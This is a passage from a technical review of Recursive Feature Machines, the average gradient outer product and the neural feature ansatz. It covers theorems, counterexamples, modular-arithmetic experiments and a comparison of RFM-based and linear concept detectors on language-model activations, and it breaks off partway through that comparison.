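Proposition 4 also does not cover later rounds. If each round squared the relative weights, as it does with s = 1 in the idealized case of equally spread vectors, a relative weight of 0.01 would become 0.0001 and the relevant share would rise from 4.7% to 83%. Nobody has proved that this happens here. The proposition also does not cover an AGOP averaged over the training points, which is what RFMs use in practice.

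The obstacle may be more serious for targets built in two stages. Dandi and colleagues consider labels that depend on d^ε hidden features, each a polynomial of degree q in the inputs. They prove that kernel ridge regression does no better than guessing until n reaches about d^(2q), because the fitted function shrinks toward zero. They expect, but do not prove, that a multi-layer RFM will miss the hidden features below the same threshold. Neural LoFi should need only about d^(q+ε) examples, which for quadratic features with ε = 1/2 means d^2.5 instead of d⁴.

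### Fewer examples than dimensions

In a typical concept-vector problem, a kernel RFM runs for several rounds on the same 400 activations, each with 4,096 correlated entries. No existing theorem covers this case. The analysis of Cheng and colleagues requires the number of examples, n, to be at least a multiple of the dimension, d, and √(d/n) would be 3.2 here, while the weights start at 1. The 2026 theorem of Zhu and colleagues requires more than d examples even for a single direction. Only the sparse-function theorem allows fewer examples than dimensions, but it assumes the relevant directions are individual, independent coordinates.

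If the activations were uncorrelated with equal variances, no theorem could guarantee that an RFM would closely recover a relevant direction here. An RFM can only return directions in the span of the differences between training points, which has at most 399 dimensions in this case. A fixed direction in 4,096 dimensions would on average have only 399/4,096, or about 10%, of its squared length in that span, so its cosine with any vector the RFM could return would rarely be much above 0.31. Difference in means and ridge probes with an intercept have the same limit because they also return vectors in that span.

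Correlation can help when most of the variance lies in a few dozen directions and the concept lies among them, because 400 examples may then cover nearly all of the relevant subspace. A theorem for this case would have to replace d with a measure of how many directions have appreciable variance. The ratio of the largest variance to the smallest is not enough, since in simulations by Cheng and colleagues, linear RFMs converged at different speeds on datasets with the same ratio, depending on how the other variances were distributed. They leave open whether one can prove bounds that account for all the variances and how the high-variance directions align with the target.

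## Do neural networks build the same matrix in their own weights?

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input vector h by a weight matrix W and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The multiplication stretches some directions and shrinks others. For two inputs h and h′, the squared distance between Wh and Wh′ is

(h − h′)ᵀWᵀW(h − h′)

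This is the weighted distance that an RFM uses, with WᵀW in place of M. The leading eigenvectors of WᵀW are the directions that the layer amplifies most.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that training makes this matrix match the AGOP. Their claim, the neural feature ansatz, is that every layer of a trained network satisfies

WᵀW ∝ Gˢ

Here G is the AGOP, with respect to h, of the part of the network from that layer onward, and s is a positive exponent. The symbol ∝ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. The preprint used s = 1, while later work allows other exponents.

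If the ansatz holds, each layer amplifies the directions that most affect the network's output, and the AGOP identifies them. The ansatz would also explain why RFMs behave like neural networks. An RFM would reach a similar matrix without backpropagation, the method networks use to work out how to change each weight by passing errors backward through the layers.

### The original measurements

The first evidence came from fairly small networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units on 121 tabular datasets. They computed the Pearson correlation between the corresponding entries of WᵀW and G, with s = 1. The median correlation was above 0.85. In networks trained on photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998 for four attributes, such as smiling or wearing a necktie. In a narrower network trained to recognize rosy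 cheeks, the correlation was 0.99 in the first layer and above 0.78 in layers 2 to 5.

In the tabular experiments, the first layer's weights started near zero, and WᵀW was computed from the change in the weights during training. Both steps favour the ansatz, because random starting weights add a term to WᵀW that is unrelated to the data.

The journal version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks* (2024), extended the evidence to convolutional and recurrent networks and to transformers, the architecture of current language models. Belkin was fairly cautious about the mechanism's scope, saying in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn* that it explains "at least some of how" networks focus selectively.

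High similarity scores should be compared with a baseline, because they can occur even before training. Tansley and colleagues use cosine similarity, which equals 1 only when two matrices are proportional. In a network with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between W₁ᵀW₁ and G^(1/5) was 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards. Raising G to the power 1/5 makes its eigenvalues more equal, which brings it closer to a multiple of the identity. When W is a random weight matrix, WᵀW often has roughly that form too.

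### Two linear layers, and more

The part of the network from a given layer onward depends on h only through Wh, so its AGOP has the same form as that of a function g(Ux):

G = WᵀBW

where B is the AGOP taken with respect to Wh. Any direction that W ignores therefore gets zero weight in G, as the ansatz requires. How G weights the remaining directions depends on B.

If B is a multiple of the identity, the ansatz holds with s = 1. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove such a result for ReLU networks whose later layers are random and extremely wide, under a simplifying assumption about how gradients depend on the weights. But the theorem holds for any W, including an untrained one, so it does not show that W contains learned features.

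A network with two linear layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x, gives a different power. Its Jacobian is W₂W₁ at every point, so B = W₂ᵀW₂ and

G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁

Suppose that the layers are balanced, meaning W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. Substituting this into the formula gives

G = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

and therefore W₁ᵀW₁ = G^(1/2).

Training preserves this balance. Let E be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. Under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, W₁ changes at the rate −W₂ᵀE and W₂ at the rate −EW₁ᵀ. Both W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ then change at the rate

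−(W₂ᵀEW₁ᵀ + W₁EᵀW₂)

so the difference between them stays constant. If it is zero at the start, it remains zero.

Tansley and colleagues extend the argument to L linear layers. The formula for G then has W_LᵀW_L in the middle. Balance lets one replace this with W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ, which combines with the matrices on either side to give (W_{L−1}ᵀW_{L−1})². Repeating the substitution down to the first layer gives G = (W₁ᵀW₁)ᴸ, and hence

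W₁ᵀW₁ = G^(1/L)

For example, suppose that the whole network stretches one direction 16 times as much as another. The corresponding eigenvalues of G then differ by a factor of 256. Each layer does an equal share of the stretching, so the first layer does less of it in a deeper network. The eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ differ by a factor of 16 with two layers, 4 with four and only 2 with eight.

Ordinary random starting weights are not balanced. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, corrects this. The imbalance shrinks as e^(−2λt), where λ is the rate of decay and t is training time. Tansley and colleagues prove that the ansatz then holds in the limit, with an error in G^(1/L) that shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt/L), a bound that falls more slowly for deeper networks. Deeper networks also took longer to align in their experiments. These networks had several linear layers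 followed by one ReLU layer, and the team measured the linear part. The cosine was highest at s = 1/L when the starting weights were balanced, and also for ordinary starting weights when the weight decay was strong enough.

### A ReLU network that breaks the ansatz

No comparable theorem exists for trained nonlinear networks in general, and Tansley and colleagues give a small counterexample. The target adds the positive parts of two inputs:

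f(x) = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0)

A network with two ReLU units, one for each input, represents the function max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0) exactly. Its first-layer weight matrix W is the identity, and so is WᵀW. If the inputs fall equally often in each quadrant of the plane, the function's slope in each input is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and both slopes are 1 a quarter of the time. The average gradient outer product G is therefore a quarter of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, so no positive power of G is proportional to WᵀW.

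The usual similarity scores stay high despite this failure. The cosine is 0.89 with s = 1 and 0.97 with s = 1/2. The Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each matrix's mean entry, is exactly 1. WᵀW and G can therefore have a correlation of 0.9 and still rank directions differently.

Adding a third unit with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero makes the ansatz hold exactly with s = 1. But the new unit doesn't affect the output, and weight decay would shrink its input weights to zero, so training with weight decay would not converge to this solution.

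Networks may not need this proportionality to find a low-dimensional feature subspace. Tansley and colleagues also trained ordinary ReLU networks of two to five layers on a target that depends on five directions in a 20-dimensional space. In every case, the first layer's weights had five large singular values followed by smaller ones, and the pattern was clearer with 8,192 training examples than with 2,048.

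Even a perfect match between weights and AGOP would not guarantee accurate predictions. Tansley and colleagues give the example of the target (1/n)cos(n²x₁) + x₂. For large n, this target has a tiny, rapid ripple along x₁. The function x₂ alone predicts the target with an average error below 1/n, yet nearly all of the target's squared slope lies along x₁.

### The Features at Convergence Theorem

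In July 2025 a rival formula appeared that needs no ansatz. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, start from the fact that the gradient of the training objective is zero once training has converged. Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to that objective. Write hᵢ for the layer's input on example i, and gᵢ for the gradient of that example's loss with respect to Whᵢ. The condition for W is

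λW + (1/n) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Now multiply from the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, ∇ℓᵢ. Rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ ∇ℓᵢhᵢᵀ

The AGOP multiplies each output gradient by itself, whereas this formula multiplies each loss gradient by the activation. The formula applies to any layer, at any depth, that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and it doesn't require choosing an exponent.

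The loss gradients are small when a network fits its data well, but the right-hand side need not vanish, because it divides them by λ, which is also small. For example, the network w₂w₁x can be trained on a single example, x = 1 with label 4, using half the squared error as the loss and λ = 0.01. Training can end with w₁² = 3.99 and a prediction of 3.99. The remaining error is then −0.01, and the gradient of the loss with respect to x is −0.01 × 3.99. Dividing this gradient by −λ gives 3.99, which equals w₁².

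Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the formula on five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). At convergence, it generally correlated more highly with WᵀW than the AGOP did. The formula is an exact identity at convergence, so this result is expected and mainly confirms that training came close enough for the identity to apply.

They also made the formula's matrix symmetric and used it in an RFM in place of the AGOP. The two updates performed about equally well over 120 tabular datasets, with an average accuracy of 85.22% for the new update and 85.10% for the AGOP. A kernel without reweighting averaged 83.71%.

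An algebraic comparison suggests why. For kernels that depend on the inner product xᵀMz, both G and the product of the new matrix with M are weighted sums of the same terms, MxᵢxⱼᵀM. The two sums differ only in their weights, which in both cases measure how similar the two points in each pair are. In an experiment on modular addition, the two sets of weights were almost proportional (R² = 0.987). If they are proportional, so are the two sums. At a fixed point the new matrix equals M, so its product with M is M². Then M² ∝ G, which gives the ansatz M ∝ G^(1/2).

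### A dataset that separates the two formulas

Boix-Adsera and colleagues then built a case in which the ansatz fails badly. The network has one hidden layer that squares its units' values, and the target is

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

Nearly every input is the point (1, 1, 0, 0). With probability 1 in 100,000, the input is instead drawn at random, with each coordinate equal to 0, 1 or 2.

At the common point, the gradient of the target is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0). The slopes along x₃ and x₄ are zero because the target multiplies these two coordinates together and both are zero there. The average squared slope along x₁ is therefore about 24 times that along x₃, even counting the rare inputs, so the AGOP ranks the first two coordinates far above the last two.

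In the weights, the order is reversed, with x₃ and x₄ ranked above x₁ and x₂. To fit the rare inputs, the network has to represent x₃x₄ with a coefficient of 1, which takes much larger weights than a coefficient of 0.02. Weight decay keeps all the weights as small as an accurate fit allows. In the smallest weights that represent the target exactly, the entries of WᵀW for x₃ and x₄ are about 14 times those for x₁ and x₂.

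After a million training steps, WᵀW had a cosine below 0.068 with the AGOP and 0.994 with the theorem's formula. Boix-Adsera and colleagues prove that, for any power s fixed in advance, making the dataset extreme enough brings the correlation arbitrarily close to zero.

Few real datasets repeat one input 99,999 times out of 100,000, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues call such settings degenerate. Still, the example is relevant in practice because an AGOP averages over typical inputs, so it can give little weight to a feature that matters a great deal on a few unusual ones.

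### Alignment during training

One possible defense of the ansatz is that the theorem describes only the end of training, whereas Radhakrishnan and colleagues had stated the ansatz for the whole course of training. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the theorem's formula and WᵀW was low for most of training and then rose sharply to almost 1. The theorem also requires weight decay. Belkin co-wrote both papers.

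Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain how gradient descent could produce the match from the start. They look at the change in a layer's weights, ΔW, because the random starting weights hide the effect. Early in training

ΔW ∝ Σ rᵢuᵢhᵢᵀ

where uᵢ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to Whᵢ, and rᵢ is the error on example i. Multiplying out gives

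ΔWᵀΔW ∝ Σᵢⱼ rᵢrⱼ Tᵢⱼ hᵢhⱼᵀ, with Tᵢⱼ = uᵢ·uⱼ

The corresponding part of the AGOP, ΔWᵀBΔW, is the same sum with T² in place of T. T and T² have the same eigenvectors. If all the non-zero eigenvalues of T are equal, T² is proportional to T and the match is exact.

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala prove that the correlation between the first changes in the two matrices approaches 1 for very wide networks with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and that the target has a linear component. Under these assumptions, a constant that is the same for every pair of examples dominates T, so both sums reduce to a single direction, the average of yᵢxᵢ. For two equally large classes with labels +1 and −1, this is the difference in means. The theorem explains the start of training and the first direction learned, but not how a network learns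 further directions.

The evidence for later in training is experimental. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala trained a network on a sum of five products, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁, and the similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP reached 0.93. When they kept the eigenvalues of B but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones, the similarity fell to 0.53. The match therefore depended on the later layers having aligned with W, not just on the size of the eigenvalues.

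Whether a network satisfies the ansatz depends on its initialization, optimizer and data. When the starting weights were large, standard training on the same task left WᵀW close to the identity, and the ansatz failed. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala then fixed the size of each layer's updates so that the first layer changed quickly and the others very slowly. With this change, the ansatz held almost exactly for any size of starting weights, and the learned features were closer to the correct ones. They also constructed data that lower the correlation at the start of training.

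### Deep RFMs and neural collapse

An ordinary RFM reweights only the original inputs, so it imitates a network's first layer. A deep RFM repeats the process layer by layer. At each layer it

1. fits kernel ridge regression to the current vectors and computes the AGOP, M;
2. multiplies every vector by M^(1/2);
3. passes the results through a random, untrained layer, whose outputs become the vectors for the next round.

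In *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) used deep RFMs to study neural collapse in trained classifiers. In neural collapse, the last-layer activations of all training examples in a class converge to a single point late in training, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. Weaker forms of the collapse appear in earlier layers.

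Deep RFMs reproduced it on three image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The multiplication by M^(1/2) accounted for all of the reduction in the spread within classes, while the random layers increased the spread. The linear case shows how this happens. Suppose a linear predictor f(x) = βᵀx fits all the training labels exactly. Its AGOP is ββᵀ, and multiplying a training example by it gives

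ββᵀx = βy

which depends only on the label y, so all training examples of a class land on the same point. New examples do so only if the predictor is right about them too.

For ordinary networks, the evidence is less direct. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues split each weight matrix into W = USVᵀ, where SVᵀ determines WᵀW and U only rotates the result. In networks trained from small starting weights, most of the reduction in within-class spread, relative to the distance between classes, came from SVᵀ and not from the ReLU. Attributing this reduction to the AGOP also requires the ansatz, whose average correlation in these networks was only about 0.74. Showing that the AGOP part of the weights is responsible would take a further test, such as replacing WᵀW with the AGOP in a trained network.

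### RFMs fitted to a language model's activations

The dispute over the ansatz has limited bearing on concept vectors. The RFM algorithm and the recovery theorems assume nothing about the language model's weights, so both would stand even if the ansatz were false for every transformer.

Conversely, a proof of the ansatz would not validate a concept vector, because the ansatz concerns the AGOP of the language model's own later layers, not the AGOP of the fitted predictor. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that, on 12 face-recognition tasks, the leading eigenvector of an RFM's M had a correlation above 0.99 with that of a network's first-layer WᵀW. But that network and RFM had learned from the same labels, whereas nobody trained the language model on the concept's labels.

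Concept vectors are also hard to check against the weights. In a transformer, several weight matrices take the same activation as input, and part of it passes to later layers without going through any of them. No single WᵀW therefore measures how much the model responds to a given direction.

The ansatz is relevant to the choice of the power s. The exponent 1/2 has been derived for two linear layers and partially for kernels, but neither derivation applies to a deep transformer. The power that best describes a network's weights also may not give the best concept vectors. For an RFM used as an external tool, s is a setting to choose on validation data, like the bandwidth.

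## What does the method find on tasks whose relevant features are known?

The recovery theorems hold only under certain assumptions, so researchers have also run RFMs on tasks where they can compare the learned matrix with a known answer, first with photographs and later with arithmetic.

### Photographs

A colour photograph of 96 × 96 pixels is a vector of 27,648 numbers, three for each pixel. The diagonal of the feature matrix and each of the matrix's eigenvectors have the same length, so one can display them as pictures.

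Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two neural networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, one with its first layer frozen at its random starting weights. Both networks fitted the training photographs equally well, but the one with a trainable first layer made significantly fewer errors on new faces, and the diagonal of its matrix WᵀW showed a glasses-shaped pattern. For four other attributes, including smiles and neckties, the leading eigenvectors of WᵀW and of the network's AGOP looked identical and highlighted the relevant part of the picture. RFMs find nearly the same eigenvectors.

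A pruning experiment gives firmer evidence than a picture of glasses, because nobody knows exactly which pixels a predictor should use. The team kept only the 2% of pixel values with the largest diagonal entries in WᵀW, blanked out the rest, and trained new networks on the result. Accuracy consistently rose, so the selected pixels contained enough information for the task.

The relevant feature is known for the photographs of aeroplanes and trucks, because the experimenters planted a star in the corner, white for one class and black for the other. The training set had 500 aeroplanes and only 53 trucks, and the test set had 800 of each. An RFM fitted all the training labels from the start, but its test accuracy started at 55.8%, barely better than guessing, and reached 100% only as M shifted its weight to the star. But the star's brightness is a linear feature, so this test does not require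 the nonlinear part of the method.

### Modular addition

Modular arithmetic provides a harder test. Addition modulo 5 works like a clock with the hours 0 to 4, so 3 + 4 = 2. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained RFMs on pairs of numbers and asked for the answer to pairs that the algorithm had not seen. They encoded each number as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its position. Modulo 5, the pair (1, 2) becomes

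(0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)

and the label, 3, becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Most of their experiments used the modulus 61, which gives 3,721 pairs, 122 inputs and 61 outputs.

An ordinary kernel fails with this encoding. The nearest neighbours of the pair (1, 2) share one of its numbers in the same position, like (1, 4) or (3, 2). Changing only one number always changes the sum, so the most similar training examples always have a different answer from the pair being predicted.

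The RFM fitted every training label exactly in every round, but for the first eight rounds its test accuracy stayed near zero and its test loss did not change. A few rounds later, test accuracy jumped to 100%. Power and colleagues reported this kind of delayed improvement in neural networks in 2022 and called it grokking. Mallinar and colleagues showed that grokking requires neither a neural network nor gradient descent.

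Because of this delay, an experimenter who chose the number of rounds by validation error might have stopped after five rounds, having seen no improvement, and concluded that reweighting does not help.

### Circulant matrices

In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. For example:

(3, 1, 4, 2, 2)
(2, 3, 1, 4, 2)
(2, 2, 3, 1, 4)
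(4, 2, 2, 3, 1)
(1, 4, 2, 2, 3)

The entry in row i and column j of the 5 × 5 matrix depends only on j − i modulo 5, so its 25 entries are determined by five free numbers, one for each diagonal stripe.

The feature matrix for addition modulo 5 is 10 × 10 and splits into four 5 × 5 blocks. Two blocks relate each number to itself, and two relate the first number to the second. After training, Mallinar and colleagues found stripes in the blocks relating the two numbers. The other two blocks had one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else.

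One exact rule for addition can produce the stripes. Let u be the five entries that encode the first number and v the five that encode the second. The score of answer ℓ is the sum of uᵢvⱼ over all i and j that add up to ℓ modulo 5. At the pair (1, 2), only u₁ and v₂ equal 1, so the score of answer ℓ has slope 1 along the u entry at position ℓ − 2 and the v entry at position ℓ − 1, and slope 0 along all others. The second position is always one more than the first, so summing the outer products of these slopes over the five answers fills one complete stripe, at j − i = 1.

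A training pair (a, b) adds 1 to every entry of the stripe at j − i = b − a. Suppose the training set has 12 pairs, where b − a is 0 for three pairs, 1 for one, 2 for four, 3 for two and 4 for two. The block is then the matrix above divided by 12. The predictors an RFM fits during training differ from this exact rule, so the numbers on its stripes will differ too.

For multiplication, the learned matrix looked patternless until Mallinar and colleagues reordered its rows and columns, which revealed the stripes. Modulo 5, the successive powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so every non-zero number is a power of 2. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, so listing the numbers in this order turns multiplication into addition. Someone who did not know this number theory could easily have dismissed the matrix as noise.

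To track the pattern during training, the team measured how much the entries varied within each stripe and how far the current matrix was from the final one. Both measures fell steadily from the first rounds, while the test loss was still flat. But they require knowing the answer or waiting for training to end, so the team could not have used them to predict the jump.

Mallinar and colleagues also tested whether the stripes are sufficient. They filled a circulant block with random numbers, transformed the data with the resulting matrix, and trained an ordinary kernel that learns no features. This kernel outperformed the RFM on both addition and multiplication, so any generic circulant block works.

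### Fourier features

The Fourier transform writes a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Multiplying the list by a circulant matrix can change the strength of each wave and shift it, but never mixes waves of different frequencies. The learned stripes therefore suggest that the RFM represents each number by waves, which amounts to placing it on a circle.

Modular addition is easy on a circle. Modulo 5, each step is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Together they make 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees, or 2. To add two angles, a predictor only has to multiply and subtract, because

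cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Several studies had already argued that neural networks solve modular addition this way. Engels and colleagues described something similar in language models that use a circle of weekdays to add days to a date.

Mallinar and colleagues prove a limited version of the connection for RFMs. A quadratic kernel trained on every possible pair implements exactly this Fourier method when each answer has its own suitable circulant block. An actual RFM uses one matrix for all answers and trains on only some of the pairs, but they conjecture that the explanation still applies.

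Neural networks with one hidden layer developed the same stripes in WᵀW as RFMs did in their feature matrices. WᵀW had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the square root of the AGOP, roughly as the neural feature ansatz predicts. Transforming the inputs with a random circulant matrix helped the networks too. With 17.5% of the pairs as training data, they reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, but without the transformation they had not reached it after 3,000.

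### A solution that is not low-dimensional

Mallinar and colleagues show that four weighted sums of the inputs are enough to compute the answer, but the matrices that the RFMs and networks learned were not low-rank. In the example modulo 5, the AGOP of the exact rule has nine non-zero eigenvalues out of ten.

A single weighted sum is enough to determine the answer, since with weights 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 it equals a + b. A function of this sum would have to jump back to zero at 5, but the data contain only whole numbers and so are consistent with such a jump. The labels therefore do not determine a unique relevant subspace. The known pattern solves the task, and an RFM can find it without finding the smallest possible set of directions.

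### Symmetric training sets

An RFM can also learn the wrong pattern from plentiful, correct data. Tomàs and colleagues trained RFMs on all pairs of numbers modulo 61 except the 61 pairs of equal numbers, such as (7, 7). The training data included 98% of all pairs, but accuracy on the missing pairs was 0%.

Unusually, whenever the training set contained (a, b), it also contained (b, a). The learned matrix had clear stripes only where they encoded this swap, so the RFM had apparently learned that the order of the numbers does not matter, but not how to add. Knowing that order is irrelevant does not help with (7, 7), because swapping its numbers gives the same pair.

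Removing a few training pairs at random broke the symmetry and restored accuracy. For multiplication, Tomàs and colleagues withheld the pairs that a related symmetry leaves unchanged.

| Operation | Kernel | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removing random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Gaussian | 0% | 98% (1 pair) |
| Addition | quadratic | 0% | 62% (100 pairs), 91% (200 pairs) |
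| Multiplication | Gaussian | 0% | 13% (10 pairs), 98% (20 pairs) |
| Multiplication | quadratic | 0% | 65% (100 pairs), 97% (200 pairs) |

With a Gaussian kernel, removing one of 3,660 examples raised accuracy on addition from 0% to 98%. When the team instead removed each pair together with its mirror image, accuracy stayed near zero no matter how many pairs they removed.

The calculation with stripes is consistent with this. Without the pairs of equal numbers, every nonzero difference b − a occurs equally often, so the stripes are all equal except for an empty one on the main diagonal. Removing a single pair makes one stripe slightly weaker than the rest, and the recursion can amplify that imbalance. Removing (a, b) and (b, a) together weakens two mirror-image stripes equally, which preserves the symmetry.

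In another experiment, Tomàs and colleagues used the matrix from a failed run as the starting M for training on a random half of the pairs modulo 29. The RFM then answered an unseen pair correctly exactly when its mirror image was in the training set. An RFM that started from a matrix encoding a different symmetry answered all the withheld pairs correctly, even though its training set was still symmetric. The symmetric data therefore contained enough information to solve the task, and the failure depended on starting from M = I.

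These findings come from experiments, without a proof. They cover only problems in which a symmetry can turn any example into any other with the same label, and most datasets lack this property.

### Wrong labels and missing examples

Pasternak trained RFMs and neural networks on half of the pairs modulo 61, with between 2% and 32% of the training labels wrong. The neural networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, while the RFMs' accuracy fell rapidly as the share of wrong labels rose. With 32% wrong labels, the neural networks' accuracy was 68 percentage points higher.

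The RFM's weakness was its learned matrix rather than its kernel predictor. Pasternak trained a network with 16% wrong labels and fitted an ordinary Laplace kernel to the outputs of its first layer. The kernel was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level and beat the network. Random circulant features also improved on the RFM. For concept vectors, a poor matrix is worse than a poor predictor, because the vector's direction comes from the AGOP.

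RFMs also did worse than networks when Pasternak drew the training pairs with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. Repeating pairs had almost no effect, and accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of distinct pairs. Pasternak also tested leaving out whole groups of pairs, such as those containing an odd number, and the networks did better in six out of seven cases.

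Pasternak's modified algorithm, K-Inverse-RFM, changes the labels before the fit. Instead of y, it uses K⁻¹y, where K is the table of similarities between training points:

α = (K + λI)⁻¹K⁻¹y

The extra factor divides the component of y along each eigenvector of K by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so a component with eigenvalue 0.1 gets ten times the weight of one with eigenvalue 1. Pasternak argues that this lets different answers share features. The factor also makes the updates less stable, so the algorithm averages M over recent rounds and uses a larger ridge penalty.

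When some labels were wrong, the modification closed an average of 64% of the gap to neural networks and raised accuracy by up to 39 percentage points. It performed about as well as the networks with up to 14% wrong labels. With resampled pairs, it raised accuracy by up to 53 points.

The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from K⁻¹, because the two algorithms also had different ridge penalties. The penalty was 0.01 in the modified algorithm and 0.00001 in the standard one, which is small enough that the standard algorithm fits wrong labels almost exactly. Pasternak also reports the highest test accuracy each model reached, which makes all the models look better than they would in practice. All the tasks were mathematical.

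### XOR and sparse parity

In the XOR task, the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ. Sparse parity extends this to the product of a few inputs, each +1 or −1, among many irrelevant ones. The relevant coordinates are known in both tasks, so they would be good tests for RFMs, but Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) used them only with neural networks in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*.

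Their training method penalizes the squared size of the network's Jacobian, which equals the trace of the AGOP when averaged over the training points. With the penalty, networks learned sparse parity in 101 passes through the data instead of 2,000, and XOR in 97 instead of 148. Mallinar and colleagues had found that a similar penalty can induce grokking in modular addition. These results connect the AGOP to generalization in networks but do not show that an RFM would find the relevant coordinates. The sparse-function theorem suggests that it could, given many examples.

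Walker and colleagues tested RFMs on tabular data, starting M from the covariance matrix of the inputs instead of the identity. With this change, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%, and the share of correct predictions that a deliberate perturbation could overturn fell from 71.6% to 68.3%. On a second collection of 51 datasets, a starting matrix that included some of the covariance gave better validation results on 17. Nobody knows the true features of these datasets, so the results show only that the starting matrix matters.

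### From arithmetic to language models

Modular addition shows that an RFM can find nonlinear structure without a neural network. Among all pairs with a given sum, each number appears exactly once in each position. Every answer therefore has the same average input, so the difference in means between any two answers is zero and the best linear predictor gives all answers the same score.

Nobody knows the true subspace for a concept such as honesty, so there is no pattern of stripes to look for. Comparing M in each round with its final value shows only whether M has stopped changing. The modular arithmetic task also has more data for its size, since half of the pairs modulo 61 gives about 1,860 examples for 122 input dimensions, or about 15 per dimension. Every label in the original experiments was correct. A typical concept-vector problem has one example for every ten dimensions, and some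 of its labels may be wrong.

The star photographs come closer in this respect, with 553 examples for 27,648 inputs. Researchers could plant a similar signal, preferably a nonlinear one, in recorded activations and check whether an RFM recovers it. Success would show that the method can find that signal in realistic activations, but not that the direction it returns for honesty is correct.

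## Does it detect concepts in language models better than linear probes?

On average, RFMs detect concepts slightly better than linear regression does, but the margin depends on the dataset. Nearly all the evidence comes from the team that introduced the method. The scores below come from *Aggregate and conquer*, which Beaglehole and colleagues posted in February 2025. The abstract of the revised version, published in *Science* a year later, claims an advantage over language models that judge a text directly but does not mention linear probes.

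### From activations to a prediction

The detector combines information from all layers of the language model.

1. At each layer, fit an RFM to the last-token activations of the labelled prompts and keep the top eigenvectors of its AGOP.
2. Project every activation onto its layer's eigenvectors. With two eigenvectors per layer, the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B give 64 scores per prompt, in place of about 131,000 numbers.
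3. Train a second predictor, here called the combiner, to predict the label from these scores.

The combiner learns from validation prompts, which the layer predictors did not train on. A layer predictor can fit its training labels perfectly even when the layer contains little information about the concept, so only its scores on new prompts show how much weight the combiner should give it.

Either stage can use linear regression instead of an RFM. Beaglehole and colleagues tested all four pairings, and logistic regression at both stages. They also report how well each method does with its best single layer.

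An RFM followed by a linear combiner is still a linear detector, because each score is a weighted sum of activation entries and the combiner takes a weighted sum of the scores. The kernel's ability to fit nonlinear functions therefore affects only which directions the detector uses. If the combiner is also an RFM, the prediction can be a nonlinear function of the scores.

### The datasets

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B.

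| Dataset | What the detector predicts | Test items | Random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | whether an answer is factual | 3,997 | 5 |
| HaluEval, general | whether a response to a general query is factual | 2,254 | 5 |
| FAVA | whether a text contains a hallucination | 100 | 20 |
| HaluEval-Wild | which of six kinds of hallucination-prone query a prompt is | 50 | 20 |
| AgentHarm | whether a request to an AI agent is harmful | 352 | 1 |
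| ToxicChat | whether a user's message is toxic | official test set | 5 |
| TruthGen | whether a statement is true | 474 | 5 |

The size of the AgentHarm test set is an inference: every accuracy that Beaglehole and colleagues report for it is a multiple of 1/352.

Most of the comparisons below use the F1 score. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really have the property, and recall is the share of texts with the property that the detector flags. F1 combines them:

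F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy can be misleading when few texts have the property being detected. On ToxicChat, PCA applied to Llama-3.1-8B reached 92.6% accuracy but an F1 of only 0.160. Most of the messages are harmless, so a detector that misses nearly all the toxic ones is still usually right.

### How much comes from combining layers

The table below averages the published F1 scores over 13 cases to separate the effect of combining layers from the effect of the RFM. The cases are AgentHarm, ToxicChat and TruthGen on all three models, and the four hallucination tests on Gemma-2-9B.

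| Predictor at each layer | Best single layer | All layers, linear combiner | All layers, RFM combiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 0.746 | 0.775 | 0.761 |
| Linear regression | 0.732 | 0.761 | 0.757 |

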